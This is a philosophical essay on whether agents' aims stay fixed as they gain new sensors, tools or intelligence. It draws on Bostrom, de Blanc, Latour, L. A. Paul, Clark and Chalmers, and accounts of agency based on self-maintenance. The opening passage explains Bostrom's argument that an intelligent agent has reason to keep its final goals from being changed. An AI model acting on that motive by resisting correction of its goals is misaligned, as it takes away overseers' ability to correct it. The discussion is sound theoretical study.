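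Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible at a single time. Even if any level of intelligence may be combined with any goal, an agent's goals might still change as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom needs a separate argument to show that they would stay the same. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has reason now to prevent them from changing. This gives it a motive to keep its goals, but not necessarily the ability, and Bostrom lists cases where the motive doesn't prevent a change. An agent might adopt a new goal so that others will trust it, or discard part of a goal that takes up too much storage. A person may decide to have a child while expecting to come to value the child for its own sake, the kind of change that philosophers discuss as transformative experience.

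Bostrom expects agents with many different final goals to want better technology and better minds, because both are useful for many things. But the benefit depends on the goal and the situation. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. Once settled, it has less need for complex information processing, much as the player doesn't need a sensor once she can open both doors.

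### Taking an agent apart

If goals and capabilities vary independently, it might be possible to get them from different sources. *Decomposing Agency* (2024), an essay that owencb posted on the forum LessWrong, divides an agent into goals, situational awareness (knowledge of its circumstances), planning capacity and implementation capacity (whatever lets it carry out a plan). A spade supplies only implementation capacity. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals, which are the patient's. In the essay's example of a publicly traded firm, the goal of maximising shareholder value belongs to the firm, which has no mind, and the board of directors does the planning.

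On this account, the effect of a new component depends on what was there before. A spade lets a gardener, who is already an agent, do more. But suppose a set of written instructions, a program that makes plans and a database of local roads are on three separate computers. Connecting them to each other and to a delivery van might create an agent, although its goal was already in the instructions.

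According to the paper, planning can in principle come without any goals of the planner's own. People can work out how they would break into a house without wanting to burgle it. In practice, though, it may be difficult to build strong, general planning capacity without accidentally including something goal-directed, which might then distort the plans. If so, adding a powerful planner to a system would also add an aim. The burglary example shows that a creature with goals of its own can plan for a goal it doesn't share, but not that a good planner could have no goals at all. Whether planning ability brings goals with it is partly an empirical question, at least for language models, because researchers can measure how strongly a model's behaviour tends toward a goal.

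### When the old categories stop fitting

All of these models assume that an agent's utilities already cover whatever a new sensor might reveal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers what happens when they don't. An agent's utilities may be defined over the states in its model of the world, which he calls its ontology. If the agent then adopts a better model, those utilities may not apply to anything in it. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and can no longer tell which states it is supposed to prefer.

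One way to avoid such an ontological crisis is to define the goal over the agent's own sensor readings, as Marcus Hutter did for his theoretical agent AIXI. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for those changes. The approach also works only if the set of possible readings stays the same, so it doesn't help an agent that gains a sensor.

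De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. Suppose $U$ assigns a utility to each state in the old model. He looks for a map $\phi$ that matches each state in the new model with a state in the old one, or with several states and a probability for each. The utility of a new state is then the utility of the old state it maps to, or the average over several states, weighted by those probabilities. To find $\phi$, he also constructs a map from the old model to the new one. He adjusts both maps until the two models' predictions about sensor readings and the results of actions, once translated, match as closely as possible.

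De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the one at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect.

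It is reasonable to call this the old goal, since the right-hand end exists in both models and the agent recognises it by the same reading. The result is less satisfactory if the agent's goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares. The same map then gives a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and about 0.5 to the middle one, so the agent goes and stands next to the right-hand end. It is unclear whether this is still the old goal. In the old corridor, the third square was both next to the right-hand end and two steps from the left-hand end. In the new corridor, those descriptions fit different squares, and the old utilities give no basis for choosing between them. The fourth square gets the higher utility because of how the map fits the two models together, not because of any reason for wanting the agent there.

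In a footnote that mentions de Blanc's work, Bostrom describes an agent in this position as changing its "goal representation". That description fits the agent that heads for the right-hand end, but for the third-square agent, choosing a representation also determines part of what the goal is.

De Blanc assumes that the agent's sensors and means of movement stay the same, and leaves the case where they change to others. A new sensor can cause the same problem. Suppose the prize behind the door is a shiny yellow lump, which the player values at 10, and a better sensor reveals that half of such lumps are gold and half are pyrite, a mineral that looks like gold. She might now value both at 10, or gold at 20 and pyrite at 0, or the reverse. Each pair averages 10, so each is consistent with every choice she made when she couldn't tell them apart. If she wanted the lump only to sell it, market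 prices determine which values she should adopt, but if she wanted it for its own sake, she has no further aim that could determine them.

A defender of the fixed goal could reply that her utilities should have covered gold and pyrite separately from the start. Savage's theory allows this, since it lets us describe outcomes in as much detail as we like. She would then learn from the sensor which outcome she was getting, and her goal would stay the same. But this assumes she already had a settled preference between two substances she had never been able to distinguish. An actual player may have no such preference until she has handled some gold.

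## The view that new capabilities bring new aims

If the player comes to prefer gold to pyrite only after handling some, her new sensor has helped create that preference. On the rival view of aims, new capabilities often change what a creature wants in this way. Anaxagoras's opinion about hands concerned only intelligence, but Lucretius made a more general claim about how organs get their uses.

### Lucretius on organs and tools

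In Book IV of his poem, Lucretius warns against thinking that eyes exist so that we can see, that legs bend so that we can walk, or that arms have hands so that we can do what life requires. He argues that nothing arises in the body for the sake of its use. The part comes first, and then "birth engenders use" (William Ellery Leonard's 1916 translation, under the heading *Some Vital Functions*). Tongues, he says, existed long before speech, and ears long before anyone heard a sound.

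He allows that tools are different. People fought with their bare hands before they had spears, and avoided wounds before they carried shields. They slept before there were beds and drank before there were cups. Because they already had these aims, they could invent things to serve them. Nobody could have invented the eye in this way, because before there were eyes there was no sight for anyone to want.

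So Lucretius agrees that direction comes before tools. His claim about organs concerns their uses, and a new use need not bring a new aim. A few lines later he explains that animals get hungry because their bodies constantly lose matter through breath and sweat, and that food restores it. On this account, an animal would be hungry whether or not it could see, and eyes would only help it find food.

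But he also describes how the senses could affect what a creature wants. He thought that things give off thin films, which enter us as images. Before a man walks, an image of walking has to strike his mind, and what he wills depends on the image. If that is right, a creature that receives new kinds of image can will new things.

The first light-sensitive patch of skin presumably arose by chance, as Lucretius would expect. But later improvements spread by natural selection because they helped animals see, so eyes are more like tools than he supposed.

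### Latour's gunman

The French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour thought that tools, too, change what people want. His best-known example is a person with a gun, which he discussed in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) and in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999).

Latour begins with two American slogans. Campaigners for gun control say that guns kill people, which he calls the materialist view. It implies that a good citizen who would otherwise only be angry may become a criminal because he is holding a gun. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people. On this view the gun is a neutral tool, which makes killing quicker and less messy than a knife would but has no effect on whether its owner is a good person. Latour admits that he is caricaturing both sides. No materialist really thinks that guns kill by themselves, and the NRA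 can't deny that a gun adds something.

In Latour's account, an angry man wants revenge but can't get it, perhaps because he isn't strong enough, so he makes a detour and picks up a gun. The man and the gun form a third agent, and Latour asks which goal it will pursue. If it returns to the man's original goal, the NRA is right. If the gun's purpose replaces the man's, the materialists are right. Latour thinks it is more common for a new goal to appear that matches neither. The man only wanted to hurt somebody, but now that he is holding a gun he wants to kill. Latour calls this *translation*, meaning a drift in goals caused by a new link that "to some degree modifies the original two". The gun changes too, since a sporting gun becomes a weapon when somebody aims it at a person.

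But the man wanted revenge before he picked up the gun, and both injuring and killing are ways of getting it. Killing looks like a new instrumental aim that he adopted because the gun made it easy. We could test whether his final aim had also changed if his enemy were publicly disgraced before he could fire. It would have changed if he still wanted to kill, but not if he felt avenged and went home. Latour's example doesn't include what the man would do in that case, so it can't show that the gun gave him a new final aim.

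Latour also asks who has never held a knife and wanted to stab someone or something. This is a better candidate for a new aim, because the wish can arise without any grudge. But if the wish goes away as soon as the person puts the knife down, it seems more like an impulse than an aim, since an aim should persist through some changes in circumstances.

In another of his cases, a speed bump on a university campus changes a driver's goal in slowing down from keeping students safe to protecting her suspension. Her higher aim of keeping her car in good condition was clearly present beforehand, and the bump made driving slowly a way to achieve it.

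### Changing the options without acting

The philosophers Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers also discuss speed bumps, but they think artefacts can influence people without being agents. In *Artefacts Without Agency* (2009) and a later chapter, they use the term *action scheme* for the set of actions open to somebody in a situation, each attractive to some degree. Speed bumps make driving fast less attractive. Mobile phones add options, such as calling one's wife in Utrecht while walking in the Black Forest.

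How attractive an option is depends partly on the agent's desires and history. Illies and Meijers imagine a doctor driving to her night shift after a row with her husband. She may well accelerate at a speed bump because it gives her a chance to ruin his precious car. A driver with different desires would slow down for the same bump. Similarly, the gun gives the angry man an easy way to kill, but that option attracts him only because he is angry.

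In *Action Schemes*, Selinger, Aguilar and Whyte (2011) argued that the original account was internally inconsistent. Illies and Meijers have since emphasised that an action scheme is only a list of options, which cannot motivate anybody as beliefs, desires and emotions do.

Their account leaves open whether artefacts can change those desires. The boat first made crossing easy, and later its owner came to love sailing. An action scheme would record both changes only as crossing becoming more attractive, even though the love of sailing was a new final aim.

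In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) think that Illies and Meijers still make artefacts too special. A faster yacht gives a sailor travelling from Syracuse to Athens better options, but storms and new volcanic islands also change what she can do. Peterson and Spahn hold that artefacts are never moral agents or responsible for anything, though they can affect whether an action is right. For example, pressing a button on a suitcase is wrong if it sets off a bomb, but may be harmless if the suitcase is empty.

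Peterson and Spahn also criticise Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher who developed Latour's ideas. Verbeek attributes a kind of intentionality to writing tools, because a fountain pen is slow and encourages the writer to think each sentence over, while a word processor makes it easy to rewrite. They reply that a path through an Alpine valley also promotes a particular kind of use, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that the path has intentions.

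This is a good objection to Latour's third agent. A sailor who sees a new island and decides to settle there has a new plan, but she and the island have hardly become an agent together. The objection does not count against the claim that tools change people's aims, however. A fountain pen has no intentions, but using one could still make a hasty writer care about sentences, and the island could give the sailor a taste for solitude.

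### Affordances and the potter's wheel

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word *affordance* for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad, and developed the idea in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). A surface at the height of an adult's knee affords sitting to the adult but not to a small child. Affordances depend on the animal's body, so they change when the animal gains a new limb or tool. Gibson regarded a tool in use as a sort of extension of the hand. A river that used to be a barrier affords crossing to somebody with a boat.

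On Gibson's account, new equipment can bring new affordances, or things an animal could do, without bringing new aims. The boat owner now sees the river as something to cross, but may not want to cross it. Similarly, a postbox affords posting a letter even to a passer-by who has no letter to post. Gibson contrasted affordances with what the psychologist Kurt Koffka had called demand character, which comes and goes with the observer's needs.

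The archaeologist Malafouris (2008), in *At the Potter's Wheel*, gives materials a larger part in action. When a potter centres a lump of clay on the wheel, the fingers feel its surface and constantly adjust their pressure. Potters can do this without being able to say how hard they press or how they decide when to add water. Malafouris says that they have to discover the affordances of the technique afresh each time, while working. He compares this to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's example of a man felling a tree, in which each stroke of the axe depends on the cut left by the last. The correction involves the tree, the axe and the man's eyes, brain and muscles. Malafouris concludes that agency belongs neither to the potter nor to the clay but to their engagement. He calls this a dance between equal partners, although one may lead at times.

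He anticipates the objection that the potter decides what kind of pot to make. He answers that we have to specify the stretch of time we want to explain before asking who the agent is. Over a few seconds, the movements of the hands and the clay depend closely on each other. Nearly all the potter's aims during those seconds, such as pressing a little harder on one side, are instrumental. They serve the aim of centring the clay, which serves the aim of making a pot. If the clay sags and the potter settles for a bowl instead of a jug, making a bowl is a new aim, but it probably serves an older one, such as having something to sell.

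A final aim might change over several years. Somebody who took up pottery for the wages could come to care about making good pots for their own sake, much as Allport's sailor came to crave the sea. The clay would be part of the explanation, since nobody can come to love throwing pots without throwing any. But only the potter would have acquired an aim, so the potter and the clay do not seem to have equal roles in this respect.

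Malafouris also cites the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet's experiments on voluntary movement. Libet found that the brain's electrical activity changed about 550 milliseconds before people moved, but that they became aware of intending to move only about 200 milliseconds before. If these timings are right, a conscious decision may not start the movement. But the earlier activity is in the person's brain, so it is no reason to attribute part of the agency to the clay.

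### A new sense and new values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they cannot assess in advance. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone something she could not have learned without having it. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what she cares about most or her sense of who she is. Gaining a new sense can be transformative in both ways.

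One of Paul's cases is the choice of a cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve electrically. Suppose a woman deaf from birth is deciding whether to get one. To use an ordinary decision model, she has to estimate how much she would value life with hearing. Paul argues that she can't estimate this by imagination, because she doesn't know what hearing is like, and that other people's descriptions can't tell her what it would be like for her. Her preferences may also change. She might now care a great deal about belonging to a signing community, and care more about music after getting the implant. It isn't clear which preferences she should use to decide, because preferences in the model stay the same.

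The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied in 2015 that she can treat her own future utilities as uncertain. She would give a probability to each way she might come to value hearing, perhaps using reports from people who already have implants, and then take an average. This may well let her decide reasonably, but it doesn't restore the fixed goal of the earlier models, since it allows that the implant may change what she values. She still has to decide how much weight to give her present preferences against her future ones.

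Paul suggests that people ask whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be like. Someone who chooses an implant for this reason has a higher-order aim, a kind of curiosity, before she can hear, and the implant serves it. Suppose she comes to love the cello and keeps listening for years after she has found out what it sounds like. Curiosity can't fully explain why she still listens. By the same test as the boat and the bridge, her love of the cello is a new final aim. Mill could still count the cello as part of the happiness she always wanted, but nobody could have predicted from her desire for happiness that she would love the cello.

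The artist Neil Harbisson, who sees only in monochrome, has gained a new sense. *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems* (Tomczyk, 2023) describes a device implanted in the back of Harbisson's skull that converts colours into sounds, so that he can tell them apart by ear. In a 2012 talk, *I Listen to Color*, Harbisson said that he used to dress to look good and now dresses to sound good. He couldn't have wanted this before he had the device, and it goes beyond identifying colours, which he could do in any clothes. But he had studied music before he got the device, so he may be pursuing an old interest in harmony with new materials. Whether his aim is new depends on whether we describe the old one as enjoying harmonious sounds or as enjoying music.

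### Exploration and the discovery of goals

Paul's argument is about people who know they face a momentous choice. Most new aims probably arise in a more ordinary way, when somebody tries things out and finds something worth doing. Psychologists sometimes describe such exploration as action without a goal, but Gozli and Dolcini (2018), in *Reaching Into the Unknown*, disagree because they think goals form a hierarchy. A person flips a switch to turn on a lamp, and turns on the lamp to read in comfort. In exploration, the lower-level goals are definite but only loosely connected to any particular higher-level goal.

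Gozli and Dolcini give the example of somebody who walks home from work by an unfamiliar route. She has a goal for every turn and will get home in the end, but on the way she happens to find an art gallery, and visiting it can now be one of her goals. They describe the underlying process using somebody who pushes a button without knowing what it does and sees a light come on. If this happens regularly, she learns the connection and can push the button to turn on the light. New limbs and tools make new movements possible, and so give their owner more effects to discover. Conversely, Gozli and Dolcini point out that an injured leg makes a person less likely to explore on foot.

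They also argue that people can pursue established goals with established methods only because earlier exploration shaped their hierarchy of goals. If so, many specific aims depend on an earlier ability to move about. Infants, for example, might form some aims only after they learn to crawl. But exploration itself requires lower-level goals, so this explains how an agent acquires further aims and doesn't show that movement could give aims to something that had none.

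The light is at most a new instrumental aim, which she pursues if she wants to read. The gallery is harder to classify. Gozli and Dolcini suggest that the walker may have had a non-specific higher goal from the start, such as "discovering something new, interesting, or fun along the way". If she visits the gallery only once, the visit served her curiosity, but if she goes back every week to look at the same painting, she has probably acquired a new final aim.

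Her existing tastes presumably affect which aims she acquires, since another walker might pass the same gallery and care only for the café next door. Someone who thinks that direction comes first could say that each walker was already disposed to like what she found, and that the walk only revealed it. But a disposition to like paintings after seeing some is not yet a direction toward paintings. Before the walk, nothing in her behaviour tended toward any gallery, and if she had always taken the usual road, it might never have.

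### Whether the tool becomes part of the agent

If a tool can bring a new aim, that aim could belong to the person alone or to the person and the tool together. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that part of a person's mind can be outside the body. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. The notebook does for him what biological memory does for other people, so Clark and Chalmers count its contents among his beliefs. If Otto acts on those beliefs, the agent might seem to be Otto plus his notebook.

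Tomczyk accepts that a cognitive process can extend into a notebook but denies that the agent does. She argues that an agent has to experience itself as the source of its actions and understand what its beliefs and intentions are about. Only the human part of such a system, in her view, does this. On consciousness, she relies on Chalmers's argument that conscious information has to be directly available for controlling what a person does, whereas Otto has to read what is in his notebook before he can use it.

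She also considers a case in which Otto commits a crime that he can remember only by reading about it in his notebook. It would be absurd to punish both Otto and the notebook. Illies and Meijers similarly remark, in discussing the gunman, that we don't send the murderer to prison along with his pistol. Tomczyk acknowledges that such consequences give us a motive to look for an argument against extended agents, but aren't themselves an argument.

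The philosophers Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza defend the idea of extended agents with the example of a necklace that detects alcohol and makes an annoying noise when its wearer drinks. If the necklace fails and the wearer gets drunk, they think it would be unjust to judge him as though he had never relied on it, and they prefer to count it as part of him. Tomczyk agrees that somebody who suddenly loses such a device is no longer quite the same agent, but says that it is still the person who decides. The wearer put the necklace on because he already wanted to drink less, so it didn't give him a new aim. It helps him stick to that aim when he wants another glass.

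Part of this dispute is about the word "agency". *Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency* (Johnson and Noorman, 2014) distinguishes three senses of it. In the broad causal sense, an agent only has to cause something. In the narrow sense, an agent is autonomous and acts for reasons. In the third sense, an agent acts on somebody's behalf, as a traffic light metaphorically does for the authorities who installed it. Latour's combination of man and gun is an agent in the causal sense, and Tomczyk's argument is about the autonomous sense, so they could both be right.

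If agency means steering outcomes toward an aim, the case for counting a tool as part of an agent, or as an agent itself, is stronger when the tool does some of the steering. When a gunman's target moves, the man sees it and turns the gun, so he does all the steering. A target-seeking torpedo corrects its own course after launch.

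## The view that agency depends on how a system is organised

On one account of agency, an agent must have something at stake in what it does, and whether anything is at stake for it depends on how its parts are organised. A torpedo that hits its target blows itself up, and one that misses runs out of fuel and sinks. Neither outcome is good or bad for the torpedo, though it matters a great deal to the crew that fired it. So on this account the torpedo isn't an agent, however well it steers.

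### Individuality, activity and norms

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde developed this account in *Defining Agency* (2009) because they found existing definitions too loose. For example, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook counts anything as an agent if we can view it as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. Bolting a light sensor and a motor to a wooden box would then make it an agent. In Barandiaran and colleagues' account, an agent must be a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms.

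A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them together. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that artefacts in general get their identity from the people who recognise them. But those people must already be individuals, and if they too needed somebody to recognise them, the explanation would never end. A cell doesn't need to be recognised in this way, because its own chemistry builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

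It is harder to say what makes something the source of its activity. Supplying the energy can't be necessary, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and still goes where it wants. Nor does it help much to measure which side has more influence, since somebody who dives off a cliff moves, after the first split second, much like somebody who falls off it. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead for the power to change the terms of an interaction:

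$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that constrain how they affect each other. The equations for *S* and *E* treat system and environment alike, but the equation for *p*, which stands for some of the conditions in *Q*, applies only during an interval *T*, when the system's own state changes *p*. When the diver pushes off, her muscles change the interaction from standing on rock to free fall, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what to treat as a condition and what to treat as a changing state, so the test is less objective than the equations make it seem.

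A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors aren't directed at anything, so they aren't actions. A kitten's need to stay at a certain temperature sets a norm, but when its mother keeps it warm, the mother is the one acting. An agent must also be able to fail, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity.

Barandiaran and colleagues derive such norms from self-maintenance. Their full definition describes a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down without the others. The network is an agent if it changes its interaction with its environment in ways that help to keep some of those processes going. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio also derive norms from self-maintenance in *Biological Autonomy* (2015). A cell's membrane holds its chemicals together,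 and reactions among those chemicals replace the membrane as it decays. If the reactions stop for long, the cell falls apart, so some conditions are good or bad for the cell whatever an observer thinks.

### A bacterium climbing a food gradient

The usual example is *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. Suppose one is swimming in water with more sugar on one side than the other. Receptor proteins on its surface bind to passing sugar molecules. The cell swims by rotating long, thin filaments called flagella. When they all turn one way, they form a bundle that pushes the cell fairly straight ahead. When some turn the other way, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, ending up pointed in a random direction.

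The bacterium can't steer toward the sugar, but it can compare the present concentration with that of a moment ago. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium delays its next tumble. Suppose it swims 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last an average of 1.5 seconds going up the gradient and 1 second going down. After one run in each direction, it is on average 10 micrometres nearer the sugar. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, it needs no information about where it is or what shape the gradient has. It gets only a series of higher and lower readings.

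This movement serves the cell because sugar supplies the energy it uses to rebuild its membrane and receptors and to turn its flagella. The receptors and flagella help sustain the system that produced them, so the bacterium meets all the conditions in the 2009 definition. Whether a chemical is good for the bacterium depends on the cell's needs as well as on the chemical. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes how bacteria swim away from sugars and amino acids that normally attract them when the concentration is high enough to upset their water balance or acidity.

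A sensor can stop being useful when the environment changes. Horibe and Suzuki also describe how *E. coli* responds to a rise in temperature by suppressing its genes for respiration before oxygen runs low. This helps only while warmth predicts a drop in oxygen. When that connection is reversed, later generations can evolve a weaker response.

Mistakes are a problem for the definition. Suppose the bacterium encounters an imitation sugar that fits its receptors but that it can't digest. It climbs the gradient as before, but the movement no longer helps to maintain it. Read literally, the definition implies that the bacterium is no longer an agent in this interaction. It seems more natural to say that it is an agent making a mistake, especially since the ability to fail was supposed to be a mark of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the norm depends on what such movements usually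 do for bacteria of this kind. But then the norm would depend on the bacterium's usual surroundings or its history, as well as on its present organisation.

### New parts with and without a stake

If the wooden box with the motor drives toward lamps, the box and its motor will last just as well whether or not it reaches one. Barandiaran and colleagues say that we shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms from outside, such as a function someone else has set for it to optimise. The same applies to the self-steering boat. The woman chose its heading, and its steering gear will last through the winter in a shed whether or not it ever held a course. A better compass would help her parcel arrive without making the device any more of an agent.

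An organism can gain parts that depend on it to survive. A transplanted kidney cleans the patient's blood and would die without it, so the kidney joins the network of processes that makes up the patient. A pacemaker may also keep the patient alive, but it could go on producing pulses outside the body until its battery ran down, so strictly speaking it supports the network without belonging to it. It still extends what the patient can do if it lets her climb stairs again.

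Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify tools. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that their conditions for agency don't mention being alive. She argues that their approach, unlike one based on intentions, can support the idea that a system of people and machines is an agent. Her objection to counting Otto and his notebook as one agent relied on a stricter notion of agency, which requires an agent to understand its own intentions.

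### Guidance from outside and inside

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) also think that agency depends on what goes on inside a system, but they don't require norms or self-maintenance. They think direction always comes from a larger field that surrounds a smaller thing and guides it. Sunlight guides a sunflower as it turns, and chemical gradients in an embryo guide cells to their places. Following the philosopher Ernest Nagel, they say that a thing is goal-directed if it tends to return to its course after a disturbance and to find that course from different starting points. They count even a rock falling down a well as a minimal case of goal-directedness.

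Babcock and McShea think guidance amounts to agency when both the field and the thing it guides are inside the system. If a rip current carries a swimmer out to sea, the field is outside her and she isn't acting. If she swims out to get away from some noisy children, her wish for quiet guides her. They suggest that this wish may be a large pattern of activity in her brain, which guides the smaller motor centres that move her arms. She is an agent to the extent that the guidance comes from inside her.

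Babcock and McShea's main example is the dung beetle, which takes a ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. It uses polarised light in the sky to keep its course over stones and through grass. They cite experiments by Marie Dacke and colleagues (2013), in which beetles fitted with small head shields that hid the sky could not find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea argue that a fixed sequence of steps in the beetle's brain would be a poor substitute for the sky, because a single knock could permanently send the beetle in the wrong direction.

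Babcock and McShea conclude that the shield increases the beetle's agency. Without light to guide its path, all the control over the beetle's movement is inside the beetle, even though it wanders aimlessly. For the same reason, they think a bacterium has more agency when there is no food gradient to follow, although it will eventually starve. They expect Moreno and Mossio to disagree about this bacterium, because its runs and tumbles do nothing to sustain it in those conditions. Babcock and McShea don't see this as a problem for their view, since they think organisms do best when they surrender some of their agency to the environment.

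If agency is the capacity to steer outcomes toward an aim, this is backwards. The shielded beetle can no longer get away from the pile, so it has lost some of that capacity. Both sides can accept the experiment's result, because they disagree only about whether to call the loss of guidance a loss of agency.

Babcock and McShea also seem to attribute too much to the light. They say only the light carries information about where the pile is and which way leads away from it. But the sky looks much the same from every side of the pile. A beetle has to set off on some bearing, and the light then helps it keep to that bearing. Similarly, the earth's magnetic field aligns the boat's compass needle but doesn't set the boat's heading of 90 degrees.

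Their definition of control may cause the trouble. One thing controls another, on this definition, if changes in the first reliably show up as changes in the second. A map would then control a walker who follows it, because she would have gone another way if the map had been different. Any animal that pays attention to its surroundings would also give up some control to them. But most people would say that the map gives the walker more control over where she ends up.

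### What a new sensor would add

Babcock and McShea think each independent control system inside an animal adds something to its agency. A dung beetle has one for following polarised light, probably another for getting around obstacles, and others that respond to the smells of dung and mates. It also has systems that regulate growth and repair. So their account implies that a new sensor can add internal control, but can also have the opposite effect by opening the animal to guidance from outside.

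Suppose a beetle could not detect polarised light until it gained a new eye. The eye sends signals to the optic lobe, which guides a deeper part of the brain, which guides the motor system. These are new links of internal control. But when the sky is visible, the light guides the whole chain from outside.

Whether the beetle has more agency overall depends on whether we use the number of internal links of control or their share of all links. Suppose it had four links, all internal, and the eye adds three internal links and one external one. The number of internal links rises from four to seven, but their share falls from 100% to 87.5%. Babcock and McShea seem to use the share when they compare the swimmers and the number when they say that each system adds to agency, and they don't explain how to combine the two. If clouds then hide the sky, the beetle loses the external link but keeps the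 seven internal ones. The internal share returns to 100% while the number stays at seven, so this account implies that a sensor adds most to an animal's agency when it has nothing to detect.

### Tomasello's layers of control

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello defends a view closer to Rosenblueth and colleagues' 1943 account of purpose. He thinks that an agent controls its actions by feedback, and that evolution produced more complex agents by adding layers of control. In *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024), he uses thermostats and self-driving cars as models because they keep to a reference value as circumstances change.

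According to Tomasello, the first vertebrates could only decide whether to go ahead with an action. He bases this partly on experiments with lizards. The first mammals, for which he uses squirrels as a model, also had an executive layer that let them imagine several actions and choose between them. The first great apes had a further layer that let them review a decision in light of new information. Humans later began to pursue shared goals and hold one another to shared norms.

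Tomasello thinks children develop in a similar order. If somebody hides a toy under a cloth, an eight-month-old will pull the cloth away and take the toy. But if she has found it under one cloth and then sees somebody put it under another, she often looks under the first cloth again. Children search reliably in the new place from about 11 months. Before then, they also tend to reach straight for a toy behind a glass barrier and bang into the glass. Tomasello thinks young infants make these mistakes because they can decide whether to reach but can't yet compare one option with another.

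If he is right, the older child has gained a new layer of control without gaining a new sense or limb. She already wanted the toy and could see it and use her hands, so the new layer seems to have expanded what she can do without changing her aim. The infants' mistakes may have other explanations, such as forgetting where the toy went, but these too would leave the aim unchanged.

*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* raises two objections to Tomasello's account. The first is that psychological agency always presupposes a living organism, which makes an animal's activity possible. The second is that Tomasello has no good reason to begin with reptiles, since many fish and invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. He could reply to the second that he was tracing only the line that led to humans, which does not include dung beetles, for example.

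Bacteria are a harder case for Tomasello. OpenEvo's *Tomasello’s Feedback Control Model for understanding the evolution of agency* lists animate actors without agency before the first goal-directed agents. Yet a bacterium corrects its movements by sensing their results, so feedback alone can't explain why he places agents later. He says natural selection can provide reflexes for predictable situations, while agents evolved to make decisions in unpredictable ones. But a bacterium can't predict where sugar will be either, and it isn't obvious why delaying a tumble doesn't count as a simple decision.

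### Whether norms must come from self-maintenance

A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and Pacific salmon die after spawning. These actions can succeed or fail, but they don't keep the animal alive. A defender of the 2009 definition could say that the bee is maintaining its colony and the salmon its lineage. But if the norm belongs to the colony, the bee seems to be only part of an agent. Similarly, Babcock and McShea say that the colony may be the agent in much of what an ant does.

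People also do many things that don't help them survive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by saying that habits and patterns of brain activity can maintain themselves too. Sailing maintains the woman's skill and her taste for it, which lead her to sail again. Both might fade if she spent enough years ashore. A boat could therefore help to create a new norm, and so a new aim, in somebody who was already an agent.

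However, nail-biting can sustain itself in the same way. If every self-sustaining habit set a norm, things would go well for a nail-biter, in one respect, whenever she bit her nails. She may disagree, especially if she is trying to stop. Self-maintenance explains how the habit lasts, but not why one habit expresses what she cares about and another doesn't.

### Whether an artefact can have norms

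Babcock and McShea accept that nonliving things can be agents. They attribute some agency to a hurricane because its rotation guides the eye and the wall of cloud around it. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* argues that goals must have evolved from very simple versions, and that these don't depend on any particular material. It proposes simple self-correcting circuits as the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, in reply to the objection that thermostats can't have goals.

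Horibe and Suzuki distinguish organisms, which generate the constraints that guide them, from artificial systems, which get their objectives from their designers. They place even a neural network that finds its own way of compressing data in the second group, because somebody else gave it the objective of reconstructing the data accurately. Barandiaran and Lola Almendros have since argued that language models don't meet the conditions for agency either.

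But a bacterium didn't choose its norms. Natural selection shaped its receptors, somewhat as the woman set the boat's heading. Defenders of the self-maintenance view can reply that what matters is that a bacterium will die if it doesn't find food, not where its norms came from. Allport similarly thought that the sailor's craving for the sea no longer depended on a need for wages.

If so, an engineer could give a machine a norm by making its continued operation depend on what it does. Suppose the self-steering boat runs on a battery and is fitted with a solar panel and a light sensor, so that it turns toward the sun whenever the battery is low. The steering now keeps the battery charged, and the battery powers the steering, so neither would keep working without the other. By the wording of the 2009 definition, the boat now seems to be an agent when it turns toward the sun, though not when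 it delivers the parcel. The new parts would have created an agent, because they completed a loop that sustains itself.

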